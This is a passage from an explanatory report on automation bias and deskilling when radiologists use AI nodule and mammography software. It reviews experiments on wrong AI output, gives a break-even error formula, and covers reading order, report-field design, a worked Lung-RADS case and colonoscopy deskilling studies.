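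Readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

On cases that the software had falsely marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area unaided. With AI, only two did so, although the software displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The experiment counted any mark with a score of 10 or more as a positive result, so readers may have found some of its "false positives", including these, reassuring because the scores were low.

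Readers may also have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from the effect of repeating the test.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift in a larger set. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and jointly decided on any that one of them had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated both steps with Lunit software, which the researchers had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

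| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening decisions | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled many more women than the original screeners had. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but the researchers believe they gradually noticed how common it was and lowered their threshold for recall. Unlike the original screeners, they also had no earlier images or patient histories, which may have made them more cautious.

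With AI, the readers' results moved closer to the software's. They missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Nearly all of individual readers' changes after seeing the output were from positive to negative, and most involved doubtful findings (BI-RADS category 3). Readers rarely dropped a finding they had considered highly suspicious.

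The effect of prevalence also matters for prescreening. In the earlier example with 10,000 scans, 1% of all scans and 2.4% of those the software flags contain cancer. Radiologists who read only the flagged scans may lower their threshold and recall more people than the simulations predict. The change in prevalence is far smaller than in the breast experiment, so the effect should be smaller too.

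### What exists for lung CT

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no experiment that deliberately showed readers wrong software output on lung CT scans. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for sonographers, takes its controlled evidence on wrong advice from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

The experiment closest to this question used real software errors. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees to assess nodules on seven CT scans. The software had marked at least one false nodule on four of the scans. Each reader first gave follow-up advice without the software, then saw its marks and cancer predictions and could revise the advice.

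The radiologists changed their advice in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven changes corrected a mistake and one turned correct advice into wrong advice. The other four left the advice wrong, though three brought it closer to the correct answer and one moved it further away. The number of assessments with correct advice rose from 94 to 100.

This result is reassuring about false marks, but the experiment could show little about missed nodules. Readers searched each scan before they saw the software's output, so the absence of a mark could not lead them to end that search early. They had also just completed a tutorial on the software's typical mistakes. The images were heart scans that happened to show nodules, all from patients with lung cancer. Several of the researchers worked for Philips. A screening radiologist who sees the marks from the start and reads mostly healthy lungs might respond differently.

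Searching brain scans for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, is more like searching lung scans for a nodule, because the radiologist also looks through a stack of slices for a small rounded object. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 examinations, ten of which contained false marks from commercial software. Most of the false marks were on harmless loops or branches. At the falsely marked places, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with AI and nine without. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

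Experience seems to protect against false marks better than against missed findings. The experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study dismissed the false marks, as did the readers in the July 2026 mammography experiment. But when the software left cancers unmarked, the mammography readers missed almost half of the ones they had found unaided. The likely reason is that readers can see a false mark on the screen, but nothing there shows them that the software has missed a finding.

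### Why wrong output is persuasive

A proposed category can act as an anchor, a starting point from which the reader moves too little. A radiologist who sees "4A" may ask whether 4A is reasonable instead of working out the category from the nodule. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, the readers' average errors followed the software's in both size and direction. Readers tended to err further upwards when the software was two categories too high than when it was one too high.

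*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A colleague's wrong opinion could therefore reduce accuracy similarly, but software gives an opinion on every scan.

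AI marks can also narrow a radiologist's search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports an eye-tracking experiment with 150 mammograms. According to a summary by the Institut national du cancer, readers looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, and spent 5.4 seconds on the tumour rather than 4.4. Their accuracy improved overall, so the narrower search was usually efficient. It becomes dangerous when the tumour lies outside the marked areas and the reader stops searching after checking the marks.

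Radiologists who concentrate on nodules can miss other findings even without software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

A radiologist may also take the absence of a software mark as evidence that the scan is clear. In an older mammography experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe, readers working without the software found the cancers it had missed in 46% of readings, compared with 21% for a separate group who used it. Most of Kim and colleagues' readers wanted the software to miss as little as possible. Many trusted that the manufacturer had designed it that way, so they worried little about missed findings.

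This trust is partly reasonable. In the example with 10,000 scans, only three of the 6,000 that the software marks as negative contain cancer. A radiologist who searches these scans less carefully will rarely miss a cancer as a result, and better software makes such misses even rarer. Experience does little to correct the habit, because misses are rare and may not be discovered for months or years.

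Reduced search may explain only part of the lost sensitivity. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the Taib team's view that readers searched with less effort when the software failed to highlight the right area. On those cancers, fixations (points where the eyes rest) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and, without a mark from the software, decided not to recall the patient.

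Fear of blame, by contrast, makes radiologists more likely to accept positive results. Two readers in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Bernstein and colleagues found a higher false-positive rate when they told readers that the AI result would be kept on file, which fits this explanation.

### Rejecting output that is right

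Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct suggestion. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, readers who disagreed with the suggestion chose the wrong category 70% of the time. The error rates and the share of wrong suggestions imply that the reader was wrong and the suggestion right in about 16 of every 100 decisions, and that both were wrong in another 19. Some readers had not opened the suggestion, so the 16 include ignored as well as rejected advice.

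*AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) measured rejection more directly. The software flagged X-rays on which a reader might have missed a nodule, and another radiologist accepted or rejected each flag. Three of the readers had missed nodules on a total of 151 X-rays, counting an X-ray once for each reader who missed its nodule. The software flagged 60 of these, but the reviewing radiologist rejected ten of the 60 correct flags. Five of the ten concerned cancers.

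False marks can encourage radiologists to dismiss correct ones. If nearly all the marks on screening scans turn out to be harmless, dismissing a mark is usually correct, and a radiologist working quickly may also dismiss the rare important one. A screening service that only tells its radiologists to distrust the software could therefore miss cancers that the software had found.

### The break-even rule

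Whether assistance helps overall depends on how much accuracy radiologists gain from correct output, how much they lose from wrong output, and how often the output is wrong. Suppose that correct output raises accuracy by *g* percentage points compared with unaided reading, wrong output lowers it by *l* points, and a share *e* of the output is wrong. The average change in accuracy is then:

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

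The software improves overall accuracy only if *e*, the share of its output that is wrong, is smaller than *g* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain in accuracy when the output is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 30, the break-even error share is 5/35, or about 14%. Accuracy then rises by 1.5 points if 10% of the output is wrong and falls by 2 points if 20% is wrong.

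Three of the experiments allow a rough calculation with real figures:

| Experiment | Gain from correct output | Loss from wrong output | Break-even error share | Error share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, women with cancer | 6 points | 33 points | 16% | 31% |
| Pesapane's team, AI with heatmaps | 4 points | 17 points | 18% | 30% |
| Lung tissue slides | 9 points | 10 points | 47% | 2% |

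The first row assumes that the software missed all 39 cancers that the radiologists lost and flagged all 16 that they gained. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between two readings. The second row uses the session in which readers also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the software, and the rate at which they abandoned correct first answers. The third assumes that all the corrected diagnoses followed correct output. Even with these uncertainties, there is a clear contrast between the software for tissue slides, which was wrong so rarely that it helped overall, and the breast software, which missed too many of the cancers in that set to help.

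The results of Dratsch and colleagues can't go in the table because the study had no unaided arm, so the gain can't be separated from the loss. If the cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult, the difference between the two accuracy figures is *g* + *l*, which is about 60 points for the inexperienced readers and 37 for the very experienced. If the gain were 5 points, the break-even share would be about 8% for the inexperienced readers and 14% for the very experienced. A product whose share of wrong suggestions fell between those two figures could help a service's senior radiologists and harm its trainees.

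A service should apply the rule separately to people with and without cancer. The software used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues missed 31% of the cancers but wrongly flagged only 4% of the healthy women. Assistance therefore reduced sensitivity and greatly improved specificity. A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off and give a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary recall.

For lung cancers, the relevant error share is the proportion the software misses. In the UKLS data, it missed 3%, with a confidence interval reaching about 17%. If lung radiologists gained 6 points of sensitivity when the software was right and lost 33 when it was wrong, as in the first row of the table, their overall sensitivity would rise by about 5 points at a 3% miss rate and fall by about half a point at 17%. The same product could therefore help or do slight harm, depending on its true miss rate.

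The gain and loss taken from breast screening are only stopgap estimates for lung screening, because both depend on how much radiologists trust the software. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited the number of large errors because readers who saw too many might have ignored the suggestions altogether. Radiologists may check a product that is wrong on 3% of scans less carefully than one that is wrong on 30%, and lose more accuracy on each error.

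### Radiologists who overrule the software

Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues compared the software's output with reports by thoracic radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital. The radiologists often disagreed with the software, which seems to contradict the experiments. If the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had been as independent, wrong suggestions would have done little harm.

The difference may arise partly because chest specialists are harder to mislead. The frequent disagreements also gave them good reason to distrust the software. They were also free to ignore its output completely, but if they did, they got no benefit from it. Radiologists may defer more in a screening service with more accurate software and fewer specialists.

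The comparison also cannot detect cases where the software missed a nodule and the radiologist then missed it too, which was the most harmful error in the July 2026 experiment. The reviewing radiologist checked only scans where the report and the software's output disagreed, and so never looked at these. Nobody read the scans without AI, so the study also cannot show how often the software changed a radiologist's mind before the report was written.

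In the randomised trial in Seoul, thoracic radiologists called more screens positive with AI than without it, which is evidence that they respond to the software's output in routine work. The trial cannot show how many of the additional positives were commission errors.

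## Reading a scan with AI so that the radiologist's judgement stays independent

Radiologists can guard against wrong software output by forming their own opinion before they see it. Reading unaided first usually takes longer, and the few experiments on it show only a modest benefit. Radiologists who have already judged the scan also seldom change their minds, even when the software is right. A screening service also has to decide what the software displays and which report fields it fills in, because some readers copy the output.

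### Reading first or seeing the output first

According to the review *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reporting took 11.3% to 30% less time when radiologists saw the software's output from the start, and 11% to 26% more when they read the scan unaided before seeing the output. If an unaided reading takes 164 seconds, as in the 2025 simulation from Seoul, reading unaided first would take roughly 37 to 92 seconds longer per scan than seeing the output from the start, or about 25 to 60 minutes longer over 40 scans. The real difference may be smaller, since the randomised trial in Seoul found no time saving when radiologists used AI in routine work.

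Two studies in the review compared the accuracy of the two orders on lung CT. Sensitivity for nodules was about 2 percentage points higher when radiologists read first. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, describes the evidence on this question as limited and varied in its results. Neither source gives separate results for scans on which the software was wrong, where the order should matter most.

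In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's output from the start, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it.

| Result | Output from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
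| Unflagged findings that the radiologist reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Mean time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings that the researchers expected radiologists to agree on. Answering first made radiologists less likely to accept a flag, but the 4-point advantage when the software was wrong could easily be due to chance. The two groups reported almost the same share of unflagged findings, so there is little sign that answering first prevented omission errors.

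If these differences are real, showing the output from the start is better under the break-even rule unless the software is wrong on more than a third of findings. But that calculation treats every error as equally serious, and the figures are too uncertain to settle a service's policy.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the software's output. They revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the software's, although the software was more accurate overall (94% against 90%). They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A service that asks its radiologists to read first should therefore also require them to look at the image again whenever they disagree with the software. Otherwise it may lose much of the software's benefit.

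Recording an answer before seeing the AI's output does not fully protect radiologists from its errors. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists gave up correct first answers after seeing a wrong AI category almost as often as they followed a wrong category shown before they answered.

Radiologists can also check the marks first and then search the rest of the lungs. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* tested this on 369 UKLS scans, using marks made by radiographers instead of software. The radiologists' mean sensitivity for nodules rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, and their reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. False positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Seeing marks first therefore doesn't necessarily make radiologists miss more nodules, at least when they are explicitly required to search further.

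Radiologists may treat AI's marks differently from a colleague's. In the mammography study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Second readers also dismissed some of the AI's correct findings. Final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI produced too many false positives at the chosen threshold.

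*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that the software's predictions influenced final answers more under time pressure. Radiologists with a long list of scans may therefore have a greater need for an unaided first reading, even though they have less time for it.

### Boxes, scores and explanations

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) tested how boxes around suspected lesions affect a radiologist's search. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew the boxes themselves but presented them as AI output with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They boxed 96 lesions, left 24 unboxed and put a false box on 12 of the 60 X-rays without a lesion. Half of the X-rays with an unboxed lesion also had a false box elsewhere. The radiologists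 read all the X-rays with the boxes first, and again without them at least two weeks later.

When the box was correct, the readers looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They spent 4.9 seconds more on each X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. In the mammography eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, readers with AI looked directly at less of the breast. The session with boxes always came first, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain some of the extra time and searching. The main analysis also left out the X-rays with wrong or missing boxes.

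Averages conceal a large difference between the readers. The table gives the number of X-rays each radiologist read correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| X-rays | Radiologist 1: without, with boxes | Radiologist 2: without, with boxes | Radiologist 3: without, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a correctly boxed lesion | 67, 80 | 79, 95 | 61, 82 |
| 24 with an unboxed lesion | 14, 17 | 16, 2 | 11, 13 |
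| 12 with no lesion and a false box | 12, 11 | 7, 2 | 12, 10 |
| 48 with no lesion and no box | 45, 35 | 31, 47 | 46, 42 |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the 24 unboxed lesions when reading without boxes but only two when reading with them. With boxes, this reader had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost exactly the figures the researchers had built into the boxes. Both were higher than the same reader's unaided results, so a service that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the boxes had helped. This reader was also by far the fastest. We can't tell from one reader among three how common this behaviour is, but it is a reason for services to examine each radiologist's results on the software's errors.

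A flag can also influence radiologists more than the score behind it. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the software gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those scoring 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the scores and triangles from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. The jump was 15 points among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the software's output. The triangle may therefore account for about 13 of the 28 points.

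A proposed Lung-RADS category depends on similar cut-offs. If the software displays the measurement and the nearest threshold as well as the category, the radiologist can see when a difference of 0.1 mm would change the category.

The lung CT experiment by Ewals and colleagues also tested the effect of explaining the software's predictions. Besides the marks and cancer predictions, all 20 radiologists saw the software's confidence in each prediction. Half also saw each nodule's diameter, density, margin and location as an explanation. Trust in the software fell significantly in this group, partly because some radiologists noticed that the software had given different predictions for nodules with similar features. The explanations made no significant difference to how often radiologists changed their assessments.

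Two expert radiologists wrote these explanations, although the participants believed they were AI output. Real products can have a related problem, since a list of nodule features may look like the reason for a score even if the network did not use those features. Such a list can still help the radiologist catch a factual error, for example by comparing the word "solid" with the image.

The confidence scores were hard to interpret. A "high-confidence" malignant prediction meant a 38% probability of cancer, while a high-confidence benign one meant a more than 99% probability that the nodule was harmless. Seeing the output made radiologists more confident in their follow-up advice in 22 of the 140 assessments, but the number of assessments with correct advice rose by only six. A radiologist who feels more certain after seeing the output should not take that as evidence that the category is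 right.

The tutorial before the experiment raised the radiologists' average score from 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-question test of how the software behaved. Their score did not improve significantly after they used the software, so a service should explain a product's weaknesses at the start instead of expecting radiologists to discover them.

### Prefilled and empty report fields

A radiologist can accept a prefilled field without examining the nodule, but has to make a judgement to complete an empty one. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared free-text reports, structured reports and structured reports prefilled by AI. Eight readers reported the same 35 chest X-rays from intensive care in each format, with at least two weeks between sessions. Four were novices, including two medical students, and four were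 residents with more experience of chest X-rays.

| Result | Free text | Structured | AI-prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert panel (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| Specificity | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Reporting time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time novices looked at the X-ray | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Time experienced readers looked at the X-ray | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

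Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Prefilling the form improved agreement significantly, most of all for novices, whose κ rose from 0.54 with the structured form to 0.71 with the prefilled one. The software alone scored 0.81, so the readers must have replaced some correct entries with wrong ones. Six of the eight readers said they had little trust in the software.

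Khoobi and colleagues did not analyse wrong prefilled entries separately, so the study cannot show how often readers accepted them. Eye tracking gives reason for concern, because novices looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long with the prefilled form as with free text. Some of that reduction could come from practice, since everyone read the same X-rays with free text first, the structured form second and the prefilled form last. The readers also typed their free-text reports, so a service where radiologists dictate may save less time.

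The fields in the ordinary structured form were set to "none" or "normal" by default, so a reader who skipped a field reported a normal result. The study therefore compared AI suggestions with default normal entries, not with blank fields. With both structured forms, readers also tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs, which had no fields on the form. A lung screening form with fields only for nodules could similarly lead readers to search less for airway lesions.

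For Lung-RADS, the safest design is probably to leave the nodule type and category fields empty. The radiologist enters the type and confirms the measurements, the form calculates a category from those entries, and the software's own category appears only afterwards. This saves the radiologist the arithmetic without suggesting a category. The software can still fill in the nodule's position, which is easy to check and does not affect the size rules.

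Deciding whether to use the software's measurements is harder, because they are often more consistent than manual ones. A reasonable compromise is for the radiologist to check the software's outline of the nodule before using its measurement. None of these experiments tested this design, but it would prevent radiologists from signing a proposed category without classifying the nodule themselves.

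### A check for each scan

The five radiology societies' statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* warns that automation bias can impair a reader's ability to oversee the software. The following check is one way to reduce that risk. Experiments support some of its steps, while others follow from the Lung-RADS rules or are practical advice. None of the experiments tested the whole sequence.

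| Step | What the radiologist does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches the lungs and airways before revealing the output. If the marks are already visible, checks them and then searches everywhere else | Experiments, with modest or uncertain benefits |
| Dominant nodule | Chooses the most suspicious nodule | Expert advice: Lung-RADS rules |
| Type | Scrolls through the whole nodule and decides whether it is solid, part-solid or ground-glass | Expert advice: Lung-RADS rules |
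| Measurement plane | Measures the nodule, and any solid part, in the plane that shows its true size | Expert advice: Lung-RADS rules |
| Earlier scan | Finds the same nodule on the earlier scan and measures it again in the same plane | Growth rule, with practical advice on how to apply it |
| Category | Derives a category from these findings and records it | Lung-RADS rules. Experiments on answering first give weak support for recording it before the reveal |
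| Comparison | Reveals the software's output, finds the entry that explains any difference and looks at the image again | Limited experimental support, from the study by Ewals and colleagues |
| Record | Writes down the reason for any disagreement | Practical advice |

### A part-solid nodule that the software calls solid

In an invented case under the v2022 rules, a 64-year-old woman returns six months after her first screening scan, which showed a part-solid nodule in the right upper lobe. It measured 10.2 mm overall, with a 3.2 mm solid part, so it was category 3.

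Before the radiologist sees any of its output, the software labels the nodule on the new scan solid and measures it at 10.6 mm. It correctly matches the nodule to the earlier scan and calculates an increase of 0.4 mm, which does not count as growth. It takes the nodule's category, 3, from the earlier report. A stable category 3 nodule drops to category 2 after six months, so the software proposes another LDCT in 12 months.

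The radiologist first searches the lungs and airways and finds two nodules. One is a 4 mm solid nodule beside a fissure, unchanged since the first scan. The other, the nodule in the right upper lobe, is clearly more suspicious. Vessels are visible through its outer part but not through its centre, so it is part-solid.

In this case, the measured size of the solid part depends on the viewing plane. On the usual horizontal slices, it measures 4.1 by 3.5 mm, a mean of 3.8 mm. The coronal view, which shows the chest from the front, gives its true size. There it is taller and measures 6.6 by 4.0 mm, a mean of 5.3 mm.

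The radiologist then opens the earlier scan, confirms from the surrounding vessels that this is the same nodule, and measures the solid part on the coronal view as 3.4 by 3.0 mm, a mean of 3.2 mm. The solid part has grown by 2.1 mm in six months, more than both the 1.5 mm threshold and the 1.7 mm by which two radiologists might differ. A growing solid part of at least 4 mm makes the nodule category 4B, which calls for further tests or a referral.

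Measured on the horizontal slices, the solid part would have grown only from 3.0 to 3.8 mm. A radiologist who corrected the nodule's type but measured in that plane would have considered the nodule stable and assigned category 2. The software's matching category would then have seemed to confirm that reading.

The radiologist now records category 4B and reveals the software's output. The two readings agree on the nodule's position, overall size and match to the earlier scan, so the difference comes from the nodule type. Because the software treated the nodule as solid, it compared only the overall diameters and never measured the solid part. The radiologist looks at the nodule again, still sees vessels through its outer part, and keeps category 4B. If the type were in doubt, this would be the time to ask a colleague.

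The record can be brief: "Software: solid, stable, category 2. Radiologist: part-solid, solid part 3.2 to 5.3 mm on coronal view, category 4B. Reason: wrong nodule type." The service can later use these entries to monitor the software.

A prefilled form would have shown the radiologist the correct position, overall diameter and match to the earlier scan. Checking any of these would have made the report look reliable, even though the wrong nodule type would have delayed the patient's next scan by a year.

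## Keeping radiologists able to read without the software

No one yet knows whether radiologists who use nodule software every day become worse at reading scans without it. The closest evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, and their findings conflict. Screening services still have good reason to protect the skill, because a radiologist who can't read a scan unaided will also struggle to tell when the software is wrong.

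### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning the software's mistakes

Deskilling, unlike automation bias, lowers a radiologist's accuracy when the software is off. A radiologist who once searched each lung in a fixed order may come to rely on the software's marks, and may miss a 7 mm nodule beside a vessel when the software is unavailable. Radiologists could also become worse at judging nodule type. After years of accepting the software's label, a radiologist might overlook a faint ground-glass rim and call a part-solid nodule solid. To detect such a loss, a service needs the same radiologist's unaided results from before it introduced the software.

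A trainee who has always had the software has no earlier unaided results to compare against, so the fair comparison is with trainees at the same stage who learned without it. The trainee may never have learned to search systematically, or to find the plane that shows the true size of a nodule's solid part. Reports written with the software may look as good as anyone's, even if the trainee couldn't complete one when the system is down.

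Trainees can also learn the software's errors. If a product often labels part-solid nodules as solid, a trainee who treats its labels as correct answers may do the same, even when the software is off. A general test might miss the problem because the trainee could still do well on ordinary scans. The warning sign is unaided mistakes on the same nodules that the software gets wrong.

### The search for direct evidence

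Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for evidence on AI-assisted diagnosis, including how well doctors perform unaided after exposure to AI. He found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, on colonoscopy, and none in lung CT. His search was not exhaustive, and he selected the studies alone. He missed a Norwegian colonoscopy trial from June 2026, so he could have missed a lung study as well.

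Sánchez calls the colonoscopy result a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. He concludes that it does not show a lasting loss of skill or a similar effect in other specialties. He also warns against taking the lack of strong evidence as reassurance, because trials are usually large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms.

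### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced Olympus software that marks possible polyps on the live video, much as nodule software marks a CT scan. Because the centres were in a randomised trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

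The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the change with those done in the three months after it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into bowel cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination barely changed the result.

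The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But these growths are uncommon, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

The most serious objection is that the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of those done without AI, so the adjustment could not fully correct for such a change.

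The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though the adjusted difference was not significant. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product had raised detection by about 20%. If the patients and the doctors' own skill had stayed the same, a similar relative gain would have taken the rate to about 34%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors searched less carefully even with AI, or the software helped less than it had in the trial, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

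In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors rushed or tired. Total workload may have risen less than it seems from the figures, since the extra patients filled appointments no longer used for screening. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushed or tired.

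Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. A service might correct a habit with a reminder, but a lost skill would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could also explain the fall. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

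If the effect is real, it could make AI look better than it is. In the second period, comparing examinations with and without AI suggests that the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but doctors had found more before they had the software. A lung screening service that tests its software by alternating days with and without AI could overestimate the benefit in the same way, so it should record its radiologists' unaided results before installation.

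### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with Medtronic's software, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

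| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while the software was on. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

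The inexperienced doctors' final rate was 36.3%, but they were examining different patients by then, and the apparent lasting improvement almost disappeared after adjustment. By the last phase they had also gained about 17 months of practice on average, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. AI also may not have caused the Polish fall. Lung screening is closer to the Polish study, because radiologists would continue to use the software between unaided readings.

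Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a reassuring signal, but ordinary practice over the three years could have offset a loss of skill.

### Residents reading chest X-rays

In *Learning from the machine* (2023), Chassagnon and colleagues asked eight radiology residents to read 500 chest X-rays for five abnormalities, including lung nodules. After 150 unaided readings, one group read the next 200 with detection software as a second reader, while a control group read the same X-rays without it. The review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* reports that, with the software, sensitivity rose from 43% to 53% and specificity from 90% to 94%. Performance then returned to its starting level. Reading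 200 X-rays with AI therefore seems to have had no lasting effect, good or bad, on the residents' unaided reading.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 X-rays. The residents read 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always displayed. Agreement between them rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with AI on request and 0.81 with AI always displayed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study assessed "deskilling" by whether the residents accepted the software's errors, which tests automation bias. It did not retest them without AI, so it cannot show whether they had gained or lost skill.

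### The case for relying on the software

Training with AI software might make trainees better readers. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes a trial in which medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at recognising hip fractures, especially those who started with low scores. Another trial, with only 15 chest X-rays, found no significant difference from a control group. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software later got better results, but the study was retrospective and covered only six people.

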